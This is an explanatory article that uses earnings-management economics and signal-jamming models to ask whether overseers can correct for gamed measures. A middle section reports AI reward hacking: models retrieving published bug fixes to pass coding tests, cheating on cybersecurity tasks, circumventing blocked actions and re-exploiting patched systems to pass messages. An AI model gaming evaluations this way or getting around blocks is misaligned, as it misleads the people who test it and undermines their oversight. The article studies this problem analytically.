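# Can Overseers Learn to Discount Signals Gamed by AI Systems?

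## What does it mean to discount a gamed signal?

An *overseer* is anyone who judges an agent from the outside and acts on that judgment. Overseers rely on *signals*, such as a company's reported profit or an AI model's test score. An agent that benefits from a good judgment may *game* the signal, raising it without improving the quality it is meant to measure. The overseer can respond by *discounting* the signal, which means drawing a lower estimate of quality from it to allow for gaming. Since at least the 1980s, economists have studied how well this works in financial markets, and AI developers now face the same problem with their own tests.

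### A case with two agents

Suppose agent A has a true quality of 70 and agent B has a true quality of 60. An overseer wants to know these values but sees only the agents' scores. If both agents add 10 points by gaming, the overseer can subtract 10 from each score and recover the true values. Now suppose A adds nothing and B adds 20. The average inflation is still 10, so the overseer still subtracts 10 from each score.

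| Case | Agent | True quality | Points added | Score | Overseer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gaming | A | 70 | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| Equal gaming | B | 60 | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| Unequal gaming | A | 70 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| Unequal gaming | B | 60 | 20 | 80 | 70 |

In the unequal case, the average estimate and the average quality are both 65, but the overseer is wrong by 10 points about each agent and ranks the agents in the wrong order.

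"Harmless" could therefore mean several things. The overseer might be *right on average*, with its errors canceling out across agents. The signal might be *still informative*, with scores tracking quality closely enough to tell good agents from bad. Or *gaming might no longer benefit any agent*. When agents game the signal unequally, as in the table, the overseer is still right on average but can't reliably compare them.

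When all agents game equally, every estimate is correct, but A has to keep gaming to get credit for the quality it has. If it stops, its score falls to 70, the overseer still subtracts 10, and the estimate of A's quality drops to 60. If 10 points is also the most gaming that each agent finds worth the trouble, neither the agents nor the overseer has a reason to change. Economists call this an *equilibrium*, meaning that the agents' gaming and the overseer's inference are each the best response to the other.

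In the stock market model in Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), investors expect managers to inflate profits, so they subtract the right amount from reported profits. Managers still inflate profits by giving up good investments, so investors read the accounts correctly but own companies that are worth less. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, and 78% admitted to sacrificing long-term value to smooth earnings. According to Duke Fuqua's *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, Rajgopal said that finance chiefs dislike the system but must go along with it or risk their jobs. This fits Stein's model, but it would also fit a market in which gaming fools investors.

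An overseer can also meet some of the conditions without meeting the others. One who doesn't know about gaming and subtracts nothing will overrate both agents in the equal case but still rank them correctly, which is enough if the overseer only has to pick the better one. An overseer can also always remove the incentive to game a score by ignoring it, but will then learn nothing from it.

Unequal gaming does more harm when the agents are close in true quality. An error of 10 points matters little if true quality runs from 0 to 100, but if all the agents lie within 10 points of each other, the score mostly reflects who games. Choosing a better number to subtract from every score cannot help, because the order of the scores stays the same. The overseer needs to know whether a score of 80 is an honest 80 or an inflated 60. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues describe the same difficulty in financial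 reporting, where investors who are unsure of a manager's incentives cannot infer the bias and correct for it.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

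The popular version of Goodhart's law claims too much. If gaming adds 10 points to every system's score, the score no longer equals quality, but it is as good a measure as ever once the overseer subtracts 10. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, point out that some manipulation destroys no information, and that information is lost when agents differ in how strongly they game. The link between score and quality can also break without gaming. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, and only the adversarial one needs another agent with goals of its own. In the simplest of the others, an overseer picks the top scorers on a noisy test, some of whom scored high by luck.

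Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI system games the measure used to train or test it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September report from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it as pursuing an undesirable strategy that scores well but is not what the designers intended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for optimization that raises the score developers can measure while worsening performance on what they actually want. The broader definition suits the question of discounting better, because a score can mislead an overseer even when the work behind it has not gotten worse.

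Rogero gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software bugs that programmers have since fixed. A model passes a task if its repair passes the project's tests. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Cursor's own account, reports that the model mostly found the published fix on the web and reproduced it nearly word for word. Less often, it found the fix in the project's stored history. The repaired code may have been good, but the score no longer measured the model's ability to repair code.

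An overseer must decide how much to discount a gamed score. Giving no credit for retrieved fixes would cut the model's score from 87.1% to about 32%. But when Cursor reran the test with the history removed and internet access restricted, the model scored 73.0%, so it could evidently solve many of the bugs it had looked up. The rerun served as *ground truth*, meaning later or independent evidence of the quality that the signal should show. It was imperfect because Cursor closed only the leaks it knew about. Without some ground truth, though, an overseer who sees scores rise cannot tell whether the model has become better at the work or only better at gaming the test.

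The same reruns show how far real cases are from equal gaming. On a sister test, SWE-bench Multilingual, Jain lists 18 model settings, and the gap between the ordinary and the restricted score runs from 0.3 to 9.1 points, with a mean of about 4. Take two of them:

| Model | Ordinary score | Minus the average gap | Restricted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 75.2 | 71.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3 | 72.4 | 76.1 |

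An evaluator who subtracted 4 points from every model's score would be right on average but would still prefer Composer, Cursor's own model, which does worse once the leaks are closed.

The spread is even wider in hacking tests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating therefore inflated the average pass rate about 1.6 times, and some models' rates as much as 5 times. Dividing every pass rate by 1.6 would leave the most inflated model with a rate about three times what it achieved without cheating. The rate without cheating is a low estimate of ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to pass it anyway. Newer models differ as much in how often they cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic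 Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported December figures from the security firm Gray Swan that range from 0.8% of test scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

If each model kept gaming the signal in the same way, an overseer could in principle measure each one separately and keep a discount for it. Rogero collects cases in which the gaming changed. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, which hosts many of the answers, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. After OpenAI patched an internal system that its models had been exploiting to pass messages, the models found a new way to use it within days. Extrapolating from one generation of models to the next is also risky, because the studies Rogero compares found conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more.

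Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that this pattern is structural because an evaluation covers only some aspects of quality, so optimization shifts effort away from the rest, and each fix tends to lead to gaming somewhere new. They use "equilibrium" more narrowly than economists usually do, since in their model the agent responds to a fixed evaluation and the evaluator never learns. The model therefore does not address whether an overseer who does learn can keep up.

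### Reading a score and training on it

So far the overseer has used the signal only for *evaluation*, which means testing a finished model, forming a judgment and acting on it, perhaps by releasing the model or choosing a rival. The agent may have strong reasons to game the signal, but a mistaken judgment does not change the agent. Cursor could discover the leaks, rerun the tests and correct its figures without any change to Opus 4.8 Max.

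In *training*, the judgment also shapes the agent. The developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, so a trick that earns a high score becomes more common. Rogero recounts a harmless example from OpenAI, which built an automated grader to give its models a "nerdy" personality. The grader happened to score outputs higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so models trained with it learned to mention them. They could have learned this without trying to fool the grader. OpenAI then used their outputs to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins excessively.

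Discounting works differently in training than in evaluation. Many training methods reinforce an output according to how its score compares with the scores of other outputs, and under those methods subtracting 10 from every score doesn't change what the model learns. The overseer has to identify which outputs owe their scores to gaming before the model is updated. A developer who works out the right average discount afterwards can describe the model accurately, but the model has still learned to game. A correction that is good enough for evaluation may therefore be useless for training, although the two settings overlap somewhat because developers also use test results to decide what to build next.

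### Why company earnings are a useful test case

AI evaluators have had only a few years to learn from gaming, and the models keep changing. Investors have had much longer to learn from *earnings management*, in which managers use accounting discretion or business decisions to move reported profit toward a figure they want. Investors are more like evaluators than trainers, because they can reward or punish a manager but cannot adjust one directly. The comparison is otherwise a good one. Listed companies have published accounts for decades, managers' pay and jobs can depend on the numbers, and the judges include professionals with their own money at stake. The truth also often comes out later, because profit that a company books before the cash arrives must eventually turn into cash or disappear from the accounts. The gaming varies between companies. Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2012), in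 *Earnings Quality*, asked chief financial officers how common it was, excluding outright fraud. The officers estimated that in any period about 20% of firms misrepresent their performance, typically by about 10% of earnings per share, and that outsiders find this hard to unravel. They also thought that 40% of the manipulation lowers reported profit, for instance to build a reserve for a worse year. These figures are insiders' guesses, but if the distortions are the same size in both directions, average inflation across all firms is only about 0.4% of earnings. An investor who subtracted that from every company's profit would be right on average but still wrong by about 10% for one company in five.

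## Does gaming stop once the overseer expects it?

In the standard economic models, the agent keeps gaming the signal even when the overseer correctly expects the hidden manipulation and subtracts it. Economists call this *signal jamming*. In Stein's 1989 model, managers inflate profits at the company's expense even though investors aren't fooled. Stein built the model to show where a common argument fails. Many economists in the 1980s reasoned that because nobody can fool investors systematically, a manager who cares about the stock price has no reason to inflate profits this way.

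### How Stein's model works

A company in the model has *natural earnings*, the profit it would report if the manager did not interfere. One part is permanent and changes a little each year, with each change carrying into all later years. The other part is transitory luck. Neither the manager nor the investors can see the two parts separately, so when profit rises by a dollar, investors raise their forecast of future profit by only a fraction of a dollar, *a*. If k is the variance of the yearly changes in the permanent part divided by the variance of the transitory part, then a = √(k + k²/4) − k/2. If a is 0.30, k is about 0.13, so most of the yearly movement in profit is luck.

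The manager can "borrow" from next year's profit to raise this year's, either by selling an asset too early or by skipping spending that would have paid off later, such as extra staff to look after clients. Investors cannot see the borrowing, because skipping such spending looks just like lower running costs. The first dollar borrowed costs 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the return that investors require. Each further dollar costs more, because the manager has to give up better and better projects. The company is therefore worth most when the manager borrows nothing.

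reported earnings = natural earnings + this year's borrowing − cost of last year's borrowing

Investors understand the manager's position and work out how much the manager will borrow. To get natural earnings, they subtract that amount from reported earnings and add back the cost of having borrowed the same amount a year earlier.

The manager owns stock, sells a share *p* of it this year and keeps the rest. (Stein also reads p as the chance of a takeover that would force the manager to sell.) Suppose the manager borrows one more dollar than planned. The company pays out all its profit, so this year's dividend rises by 1. Investors have already settled on their deduction, so they mistake the extra dollar for natural earnings and expect *a* more dollars in every future year. That stream is worth a/r today, and the manager collects it on the stock sold, for a gain of p × a/r. Next year's profit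 then falls by c'(borrowing), the cost of the last dollar borrowed. The manager bears that loss only on the stock kept, and a year later. Borrowing stops when the gain equals the loss:

1 + p × a/r = (1 − p) × c'(borrowing) / (1 + r)

Rearranging gives Stein's condition:

c'(borrowing) = [(1 + r)/(1 − p)] × [1 + p × a/r]

If r = 0.10, p = 0.10 and a = 0.30, an extra dollar of profit raises the stock price by $3, of which the manager collects $0.30. The right-hand side is 1.22 × 1.30, or about 1.59, so the manager keeps borrowing until the last dollar of profit today costs $1.59 next year. A manager who sold no stock would stop at $1.10, the efficient level. The manager therefore passes up hidden projects that return less than 59%, although any return above 10% would make the company more valuable.

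Most, but not all, of the distortion comes from the effect on the stock price. If a were zero, so that this year's profit had no effect on forecasts, the manager would still go as far as 1.22, because whoever buys the stock unknowingly takes on part of next year's cost.

### Why honesty is not an equilibrium

If investors expected no borrowing, the first dollar borrowed would bring the manager 1.30 and cost only 0.90 in today's money, so the manager would borrow and the investors would be wrong. If they expect the full amount, their deduction is a fixed sum, so one more dollar of reported profit still raises the price by 3. Stein's condition does not depend on the amount investors expect, so expecting the gaming removes the profit from it but leaves the incentive unchanged.

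Suppose that borrowing x dollars costs 1.1x + 0.0244x² the next year. With the values above, the manager borrows 10 a year and repays 13.4. Now suppose the company has natural earnings of 100 and the manager secretly skips one year's borrowing.

| | Borrows 10, as expected | Skips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Natural earnings | 100 | 100 |
| Reported earnings | 96.6 | 86.6 |
| Investors' estimate of natural earnings | 100 | 90 |
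| Effect on stock price | none | −30 |
| Repayment next year | 13.4 | 0 |

The company gains from the honest year, since it gives up 10 now to save 13.4 later, worth 12.2 today. The stock falls anyway, and the manager ends up about 2 worse off (measured as if the manager owned the whole company). The first column also shows that once the borrowing becomes routine, reported profit is *lower* than under honest accounts, because each year's repayment exceeds that year's borrowing.

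Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. In the cooperative outcome here, managers don't borrow and investors make no deduction, but this can't last because managers would then gain by borrowing. The analogy is a little loose, since investors only want to price the stock correctly and have no temptation to defect. Managers are trapped because they can't make a believable promise. A manager who could commit to honest accounts in a way that investors could check would gain by doing so.

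The model also implies that stock prices would rise when companies announce new investment, whether or not managers were investing too little. If managers accept only projects that return 59%, an announcement is even better news than if they accepted everything above 10%. This weakens the economist Michael Jensen's argument that, because prices do tend to rise on such announcements, managers have no reason to cut investment for the sake of the stock price.

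*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) offers a better test, which looks at p. It uses the dates on which chief executives' stock and options vest, leaving them free to sell. Grants made years earlier largely fix these dates, so current business conditions are unlikely to drive them. When the amount vesting in a quarter was one standard deviation higher, growth in research and capital spending (measured against total assets) was an annualized 0.2% lower, a drop equal to 11% of the average investment rate. This is the direction Stein predicts. The cuts may have corrected earlier overspending, though Edmans and colleagues found no accompanying improvement in operating costs or sales growth, which counts against that explanation. They could observe how much companies invested but not whether the lost projects were good ones.

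### Holmström's career concerns

Stein adapted the mechanism from Bengt Holmström's work on careers, which first appeared in 1982 and again as *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). In Holmström's model nobody knows how able a manager is, including the manager. Employers judge ability from output, and effort also raises output, so the manager works harder in order to look more able. Employers expect this and discount the output accordingly. A manager who slackened would then seem less able than they are. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, fixed some errors in the mathematics and found the results qualitatively unchanged.)

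Effort in a job is often useful, and Holmström concluded that career motives can do good as well as harm. Signal jamming is wasteful only to the extent that the agent raises the signal through actions that are worthless or, as with Stein's managers, harmful. This matters a lot to an overseer who can choose what to measure, because the same pressure can lead to hidden borrowing or honest hard work, depending on the setting.

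Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009), in *Career concerns incentives*, tested signal jamming in a laboratory. Each "manager" received a random ability from 0 to 19, which nobody saw, and chose an effort level from 0 to 19 at a cost that rose with effort. "Firms" saw only the sum of the two and bid for managers, although only ability was worth anything to them. Managers chose an average effort of 6.96. In a control treatment, firms saw ability separately, so effort could not raise the firms' bids, but managers still chose 4.17 on average, apparently by mistake. The incentive to jam the signal therefore accounts for only about 2.8 of the 6.96 units of effort.

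After eight of the twelve rounds, the firms' stated estimates of ability matched the truth well on average. But their bids rose by only about 0.4 units for each extra unit of score, when in theory they should have risen by one. Part of the shortfall was unrelated to gaming, since bids also rose too little with ability in the control. Koch and colleagues attribute the rest partly to the managers, who chose very different levels of effort and so left firms unsure how much of a high score reflected ability.

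### Exact decoding when agents know their own quality

The agents in Stein's and Holmström's models know no more about their own quality than the overseer does. When agents do know more, costly signals can reveal their quality. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives an example in which one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. Education doesn't make either group more productive, but y units of it cost the first group y and the second group y/2.

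Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would have 0.5 left after paying for it, so they skip it and take the wage of 1. A more productive worker would have 1.25 left, so they get the education. The employer's belief turns out to be true, and each worker's education reveals their productivity exactly. This is a *separating* equilibrium, in which good and bad agents send different signals. (In a *pooling* equilibrium they send the same one.) Any threshold between 1 and 2 would also separate the workers.

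If the two groups are equal in size, an employer with no signal to go on would pay everyone the average, 1.5, and both groups would be better off than they are with signaling. With signaling, the employer at least learns who belongs to which group. Stein points out that with signal jamming, investors end up knowing only what they would have learned from honest accounts.

Spence's workers choose between two levels of education, whereas a company can report any number it likes. Jiang gives the simplest version of that case in *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides. As a numerical illustration, suppose a manager knows the company's true value, gains 1 for each point on the stock price, and pays 0.05x² to inflate the report by x points. The cost of one more point reaches 1 at x = 10, so every manager adds 10. Investors subtract 10 and learn every company's value exactly. Each manager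 has spent 5 and gained nothing, but one who stayed honest would save 5 and lose 10 on the price, because investors would still subtract 10. The same incentives would explain why the two agents described at the start each gamed their signal by 10 points.

In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) proved that exact decoding is possible under much broader conditions. An important one is that better agents can send a high signal more easily. In the numbers just given, an agent of quality 70 has to inflate by 10 points to score 80, while an agent of quality 60 has to inflate by 20. Under these conditions, agents inflate their claims, and an overseer who knows by how much can work backwards from each claim to the truth, but one who takes the claims at face value is deceived.

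So gaming in these models is harmless in two of the three senses. The overseer is right on average, and the signal is as informative as it would be without gaming. (Stein's investors still cannot tell permanent profit from luck, but they couldn't with honest accounts either.) Gaming is still harmful in the third sense, because any agent who stopped alone would be worse off, so all of them keep putting resources into inflation that no longer fools anyone.

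### What exact decoding depends on

A signal is informative only if it is harder for bad agents to produce than for good ones, and new technology can remove that difference. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online labor platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Letters became better tailored to the job, and the correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers fell by 52%. Employers turned to workers' job histories, which are harder to improve with a writing tool.

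However, cheap imitation does not have to ruin a signal. In *AI and the Market for Signals*, Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) model workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own, and they find an equilibrium in which employers still learn every worker's ability. Less able workers buy some or all of what they submit. This raises the amount better workers must submit to distinguish themselves, so unless AI output is very cheap, the best workers put in more effort than before AI. If the work has no value except as a signal, as with most coursework, no worker gains from access to AI. As the price of AI output falls toward zero, the amount workers submit in the model grows without limit, but a cover letter can match a job posting only so closely. This may partly explain why the platform's employers did worse than those in the model.

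An upper limit on the signal keeps the overseer from decoding every agent exactly, even when gaming is hard. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analyzes a scale with such a limit, like a test marked out of 100. Each agent has to claim a little more than the agent just below it would, so the strongest agents reach the top of the scale and all make the maximum claim. The overseer can at best sort these agents into broad groups, though it can still decode the weaker ones exactly if lying is hard enough. As lying gets easier, inflation grows and more agents make the maximum claim. The 2007 result, in which the overseer decodes every agent exactly, relies on a scale with no upper limit.

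Finally, the overseer has to know what the agent stands to gain and lose by gaming. Stein's investors can work out the right deduction only because they know p and the cost of borrowing. Without that knowledge, they would face the difficulty that Bertomeu and colleagues describe.

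## When does gaming destroy information that no discount can restore?

Unlike Stein's investors, real investors know only roughly how much a manager stands to gain from inflating profits. One chief executive may be about to sell stock while another plans to hold it for ten years, and outsiders often can't tell them apart. *Reporting Bias* (2000), by the accounting researchers Fischer and Verrecchia, models a market with this problem. Investors in the model correctly subtract the average inflation from reported profits, but they don't know how much each manager added.

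### Managers with unknown motives

Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, a set of Stanford lecture slides named after the paper, works through the model. A manager sees the company's earnings and reports them with some bias added. The manager tries to maximize

x × stock price − c × bias² / 2

where x is how much the manager cares about the price and c sets the cost of bias. Everyone knows c, but only the manager knows x. Investors know just the average of x and how widely it varies. It can even be negative, since, as Jiang points out, a manager may want a lower price in the short term.

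Let b be the *weight* that investors put on the report, meaning how much the price rises for each extra dollar of reported earnings. One more dollar of bias gains the manager x × b and costs c × bias, so the manager adds bias until the two are equal, at x × b / c. Investors can work out this formula too, but they don't know x, so they can only subtract the average bias. They therefore overvalue companies whose managers care more than average about the price and undervalue the rest. Because some of the variation in reports now comes from differences between managers rather than between companies, investors also react less to each reported dollar than they would if the reports were honest.

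Nguyen finds that some managers in this model are better off than they would be if nobody could bias a report, whereas none are when investors know the managers' incentives. If managers on average want a high price, the ones who gain are those who want it more than twice as strongly as the average and those who want a low price. The rest lose, because the investors' deduction lowers their payoff by more than their own bias raises it.

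### Two traits in one signal

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models the problem more generally. Each agent has two hidden traits. The first is its natural action, the signal it would send if nothing were at stake, which here stands for quality. The second is its *gaming ability*, or how strongly it inflates the signal for a given reward. Gaming ability can reflect skill, a strong desire for the reward or a willingness to cheat. The overseer sees only a single number that depends on both traits.

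Exact decoding relied on better agents finding it easier to send a high signal. That condition fails here because a mediocre agent with a lot of gaming ability may reach a high score more easily than a good agent with little. Frankel and Kartik show that as the stakes rise, the signal carries more information about gaming ability and less about quality.

A simple linear version of the model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose quality and gaming ability are independent of each other and each has a variance of 1. An agent that inflates its signal by d gains b × d in the overseer's estimate and pays d² / (2 × m × gaming ability). The number m covers whatever makes all agents game more, such as higher stakes or a signal that is easier to manipulate. The agent stops when the gain from a little more inflation equals its cost, which happens at d = m × b × gaming ability. The overseer therefore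 sees

signal = quality + m × b × gaming ability

Fischer and Verrecchia's model has the same form, with x as gaming ability and 1/c as m. Investors cannot tell a manager who badly wants a high share price from one who can easily inflate reported earnings.

The overseer now has to choose b. The best weight for estimating quality from the signal is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the signal. The covariance is 1 and the variance is 1 + m²b², so b = 1/(1 + m²b²), or

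b(1 + m²b²) = 1

The weight appears on both sides because it determines how much agents game, and their gaming determines the best weight. A solution is a *fixed point*, meaning a weight that is still the best estimate given the gaming it causes. The left side increases with b, so each m has exactly one solution. The solution is 0.5 for m = 2, since 0.5 × (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 1, and 0.2 for m = 10, since 0.2 × (1 + 100 × 0.04) = 1. This does not establish whether an overseer who keeps re-estimating the weight would reach the fixed point.

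| m | Weight b | Share of variation in quality explained | Share of variation in gaming ability explained | Chance of ranking two agents correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 81% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 65% |

The squared correlation between signal and quality is also 1/(1 + m²b²), so the weight equals the share of variation in quality that the signal still explains. The last column assumes that both traits are normally distributed. An overseer who guessed would be right 50% of the time. At m = 10, the signal is a much better measure of gaming ability than of quality.

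For example, suppose m = 2, quality averages 60 points, and inflation averages 30, each with a standard deviation of 10. The overseer sees a score of 110. Subtracting the average inflation leaves 80, which is 20 points above average quality. The overseer attributes half of those 20 points to quality and estimates 70. But the agent may have a quality of 80 and have inflated its score by the average 30, or it may have a quality of 60 and have inflated by 50.

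If both traits are normally distributed, no other formula does better than this one. With other distributions, a better formula can exist. For example, if all gamers scored far above anything an honest agent could reach, the overseer could identify them by their scores.

Frankel and Kartik also find that showing a signal to more observers can make it less informative for those who already had it. Suppose m = 1 and a second overseer, whose judgment matters just as much to the agents, starts using the same score. Each point is then worth twice as much to the agents, which effectively raises m to 2. The share of quality that the score explains falls from 0.68 to 0.50 for both overseers.

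### Average gaming and unequal gaming

The average gaming ability appears nowhere in the equation for b. If it were 300 instead of 3, the overseer would subtract a larger number and learn exactly as much. The harm comes from differences between agents. Frankel and Kartik, in their paper on manipulable data, show that when the variances are not 1, the weight depends on

k = m × (standard deviation of gaming ability) / (standard deviation of quality)

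When the traits are independent, k replaces m in the equation, so halving the differences in gaming ability preserves as much information as halving m does.

Agents can even game more while the overseer learns more. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) notes that managers misreport more when investors know more about their incentives, because prices then respond more strongly to reports. In the example with m = 2, inflation averages 30 points. If every agent had the average gaming ability, the weight would rise from 0.5 to 1 and every agent would inflate by 60 points, but the overseer would recover each agent's quality exactly.

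When gaming is unequal, the overseer has to do more than subtract. Suppose an overseer subtracts the right average but takes every remaining point at face value, which means using a weight of 1. Agents respond to that weight, and the overseer's mean squared error comes to m². At m = 1 this equals the variance of quality, so the overseer would do just as well by ignoring the signal and rating every agent as average. At m = 2 the error is four times as large as that. With the fixed-point weight of 0.5, it would be only half as large. (An overseer who could commit in advance to a slightly lower weight would do better still, because agents would game less.)

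### When gaming ability is worth knowing about

Quality and gaming ability may be correlated. Frankel and Kartik suggest that richer families can give students both better schooling and more test preparation, while online sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. In the linear model with m = 1, a correlation of 0.5 raises the share of quality explained from 0.68 to 0.85, because heavy gamers tend to be good agents. A correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 0.47.

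*Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) found a case in which higher stakes made a signal more useful. Between 2009 and 2017, Brazil's federal universities switched at different times to a national exam, the ENEM, for admissions. Even before the switch, many final-year school students took the exam because the government used it to measure school quality. Similar students therefore took the same exam with low stakes in some states and years and high stakes in others.

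Once the test's stakes rose, the gap in scores between private and public school students widened by about 10%. The gains were especially large at private schools that build their teaching around test preparation. But the correlation between scores and staying in college and graduating also rose, by roughly 10–30% depending on the measure. It rose even among students in the same college programs, so the increase did not come only from high scorers getting into programs with higher graduation rates. The evidence on later earnings was inconclusive.

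This doesn't contradict *Muddled Information*, which is about how well a signal reveals the score an agent would get without pressure. But universities want to know who will do well in college, and preparing for a hard exam may take some of the same qualities. Reyes and colleagues found that private school students improved across a wide range of skills, and more on those that best predicted college results. Much of their preparation therefore raised the quality that the exam was meant to show, so it wasn't gaming in the sense used here. An overseer who treated every gain made under pressure as inflation would throw away useful information.

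### Ceilings

Even when agents are equally able to game a test, gaming destroys information if they reach the top of the scale, as in Kartik's model. If two agents who deserve 70 and 60 out of 100 can each inflate their score by as much as 40 points with little effort, both score 100.

An appendix to Frankel and Kartik's paper on manipulable data analyzes the extreme case of a pass/fail test. Good agents always pass, while bad agents pass only if they cheat, which is equally burdensome for all of them. The overseer rates each agent by the probability that it is good, and agents want a high rating.

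Suppose half the agents are good and cheating reduces an agent's payoff by 0.3. If all the bad agents cheat, everyone passes and a pass earns a rating of 0.5. The overseer would know that an agent that failed was bad and rate it 0, so cheating gains a bad agent 0.5 and loses it only 0.3. If some bad agents stayed honest, a pass would be better evidence of quality and would earn more than 0.5, which would make cheating even more attractive. Pooling is therefore the only equilibrium, and the overseer learns nothing from the test. The overseer's ratings are still right on average, since half of the agents that pass are good.

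Unlike in the linear model, the level of gaming matters here. If cheating cost 0.7 instead, then by the same reasoning about 43% of the bad agents would cheat, and an agent that passed would have a 70% chance of being good. No agent would cheat if it cost more than 1.

### Not knowing which measure an agent has gamed

Overseers often use several measures at once. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the linear model to agents with several features, each with its own true level and its own gaming ability. For example, a lender may look at how long a borrower has had credit and how much of the available credit the borrower uses. Borrowers can improve the second figure by spreading their spending over more cards, without becoming any less likely to default. In equilibrium, agents inflate each feature in proportion to their ability to game it. The lender can subtract this inflation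 if all borrowers are equally good at gaming, but otherwise cannot tell a careful borrower from one who is skilled at spreading spending across cards.

An overseer can lose information even when every agent games by the same total amount. Suppose each agent adds 20 points to one of two tests. Half choose the first test and half the second, and the overseer can't tell which. Without gaming, an agent that scores 70 on both tests would have scored either 50 and 70 or 70 and 50. If both tests matter equally, the overseer can still recover what it needs, because the true total is 120 either way. But if the overseer needs an agent for work that depends only on the first test, its best estimate is 60, which is wrong by 10 points for every such agent. The cause is again unequal gaming, because on each test some agents add 20 points and others add none.

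Using several signals can also reduce the loss if they reflect the same quality and an agent's ability to game one is unrelated to its ability to game another. In the linear model with m = 2, adding a second such signal raises the share of quality explained from 0.50 to 0.77. The errors partly cancel, and agents inflate each signal less because the overseer puts less weight on it.

### When the loss disappears

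If the signal has no ceiling, the loss disappears when all agents have the same gaming ability. The variation in the signal then comes entirely from quality, and the best weight is 1 for any m. The loss also disappears if the overseer can observe each agent's gaming ability and subtract that agent's inflation. To do this, Fischer and Verrecchia's investors would need to know each manager's x. Jiang cites a study of American pay disclosures supporting the prediction that investors respond more to earnings when they know more about managers' incentives.

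Partial knowledge of agents' gaming ability helps less than one might expect, because the overseer then puts more weight on the signal, which makes gaming more rewarding. Suppose m = 2, where the signal explains half the variation in quality, and the overseer learns enough about each agent to account for three quarters of the variation in gaming ability. The share of the variation in quality that the signal explains would rise to 0.80 if agents kept gaming as before, but it settles at 0.68 once they respond to the stronger incentive. At m = 10, the overseer would have to account for 99% of the variation in gaming ability to reach 0.68.

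## Does experience lead an overseer to the right discount?

An overseer who knew how much agents differ in gaming ability could calculate the fixed-point weight. Most overseers have to find it by trial and error, and Frankel and Kartik describe how they might do so. An overseer collects data before anyone has a reason to game and fits a rule to the data. Once the rule is in use, agents game it, so the overseer collects new data and fits a new rule, and the agents respond to that one too. The overseer might eventually reach a fixed point this way, but even in the simple linear model it sometimes never does.

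### Re-estimating the weight

Suppose that quality and gaming ability are independent, each with a variance of 1, and that the overseer learns every agent's true quality at the end of each round. (Few real overseers get ground truth this good.) If agents faced a weight of b in one round, the weight that best fits their data is

next weight = 1/(1 + m²b²)

The figures below are calculated from this formula. Frankel and Kartik do not report them. The overseer starts with a weight of 1, which is correct when nobody games the signal.

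| Round | m = 1 | m = 4 | m = 4, moving halfway each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Eventually | 0.68 | 0.93 and 0.07 in turn | 0.34 |

At m = 1 the overseer keeps overshooting. A high weight gives agents more reason to game the signal, so the next batch of data is poor and the overseer cuts the weight too far. Agents then game less, the data improve, and the overseer raises the weight again. Each swing is more than a third smaller than the last, so the weight settles near 0.68.

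At m = 4 the swings never die out. The overseer ends up trusting the signal almost completely in one round and almost ignoring it in the next. There is a fixed point at 0.34, but the overseer keeps overshooting it.

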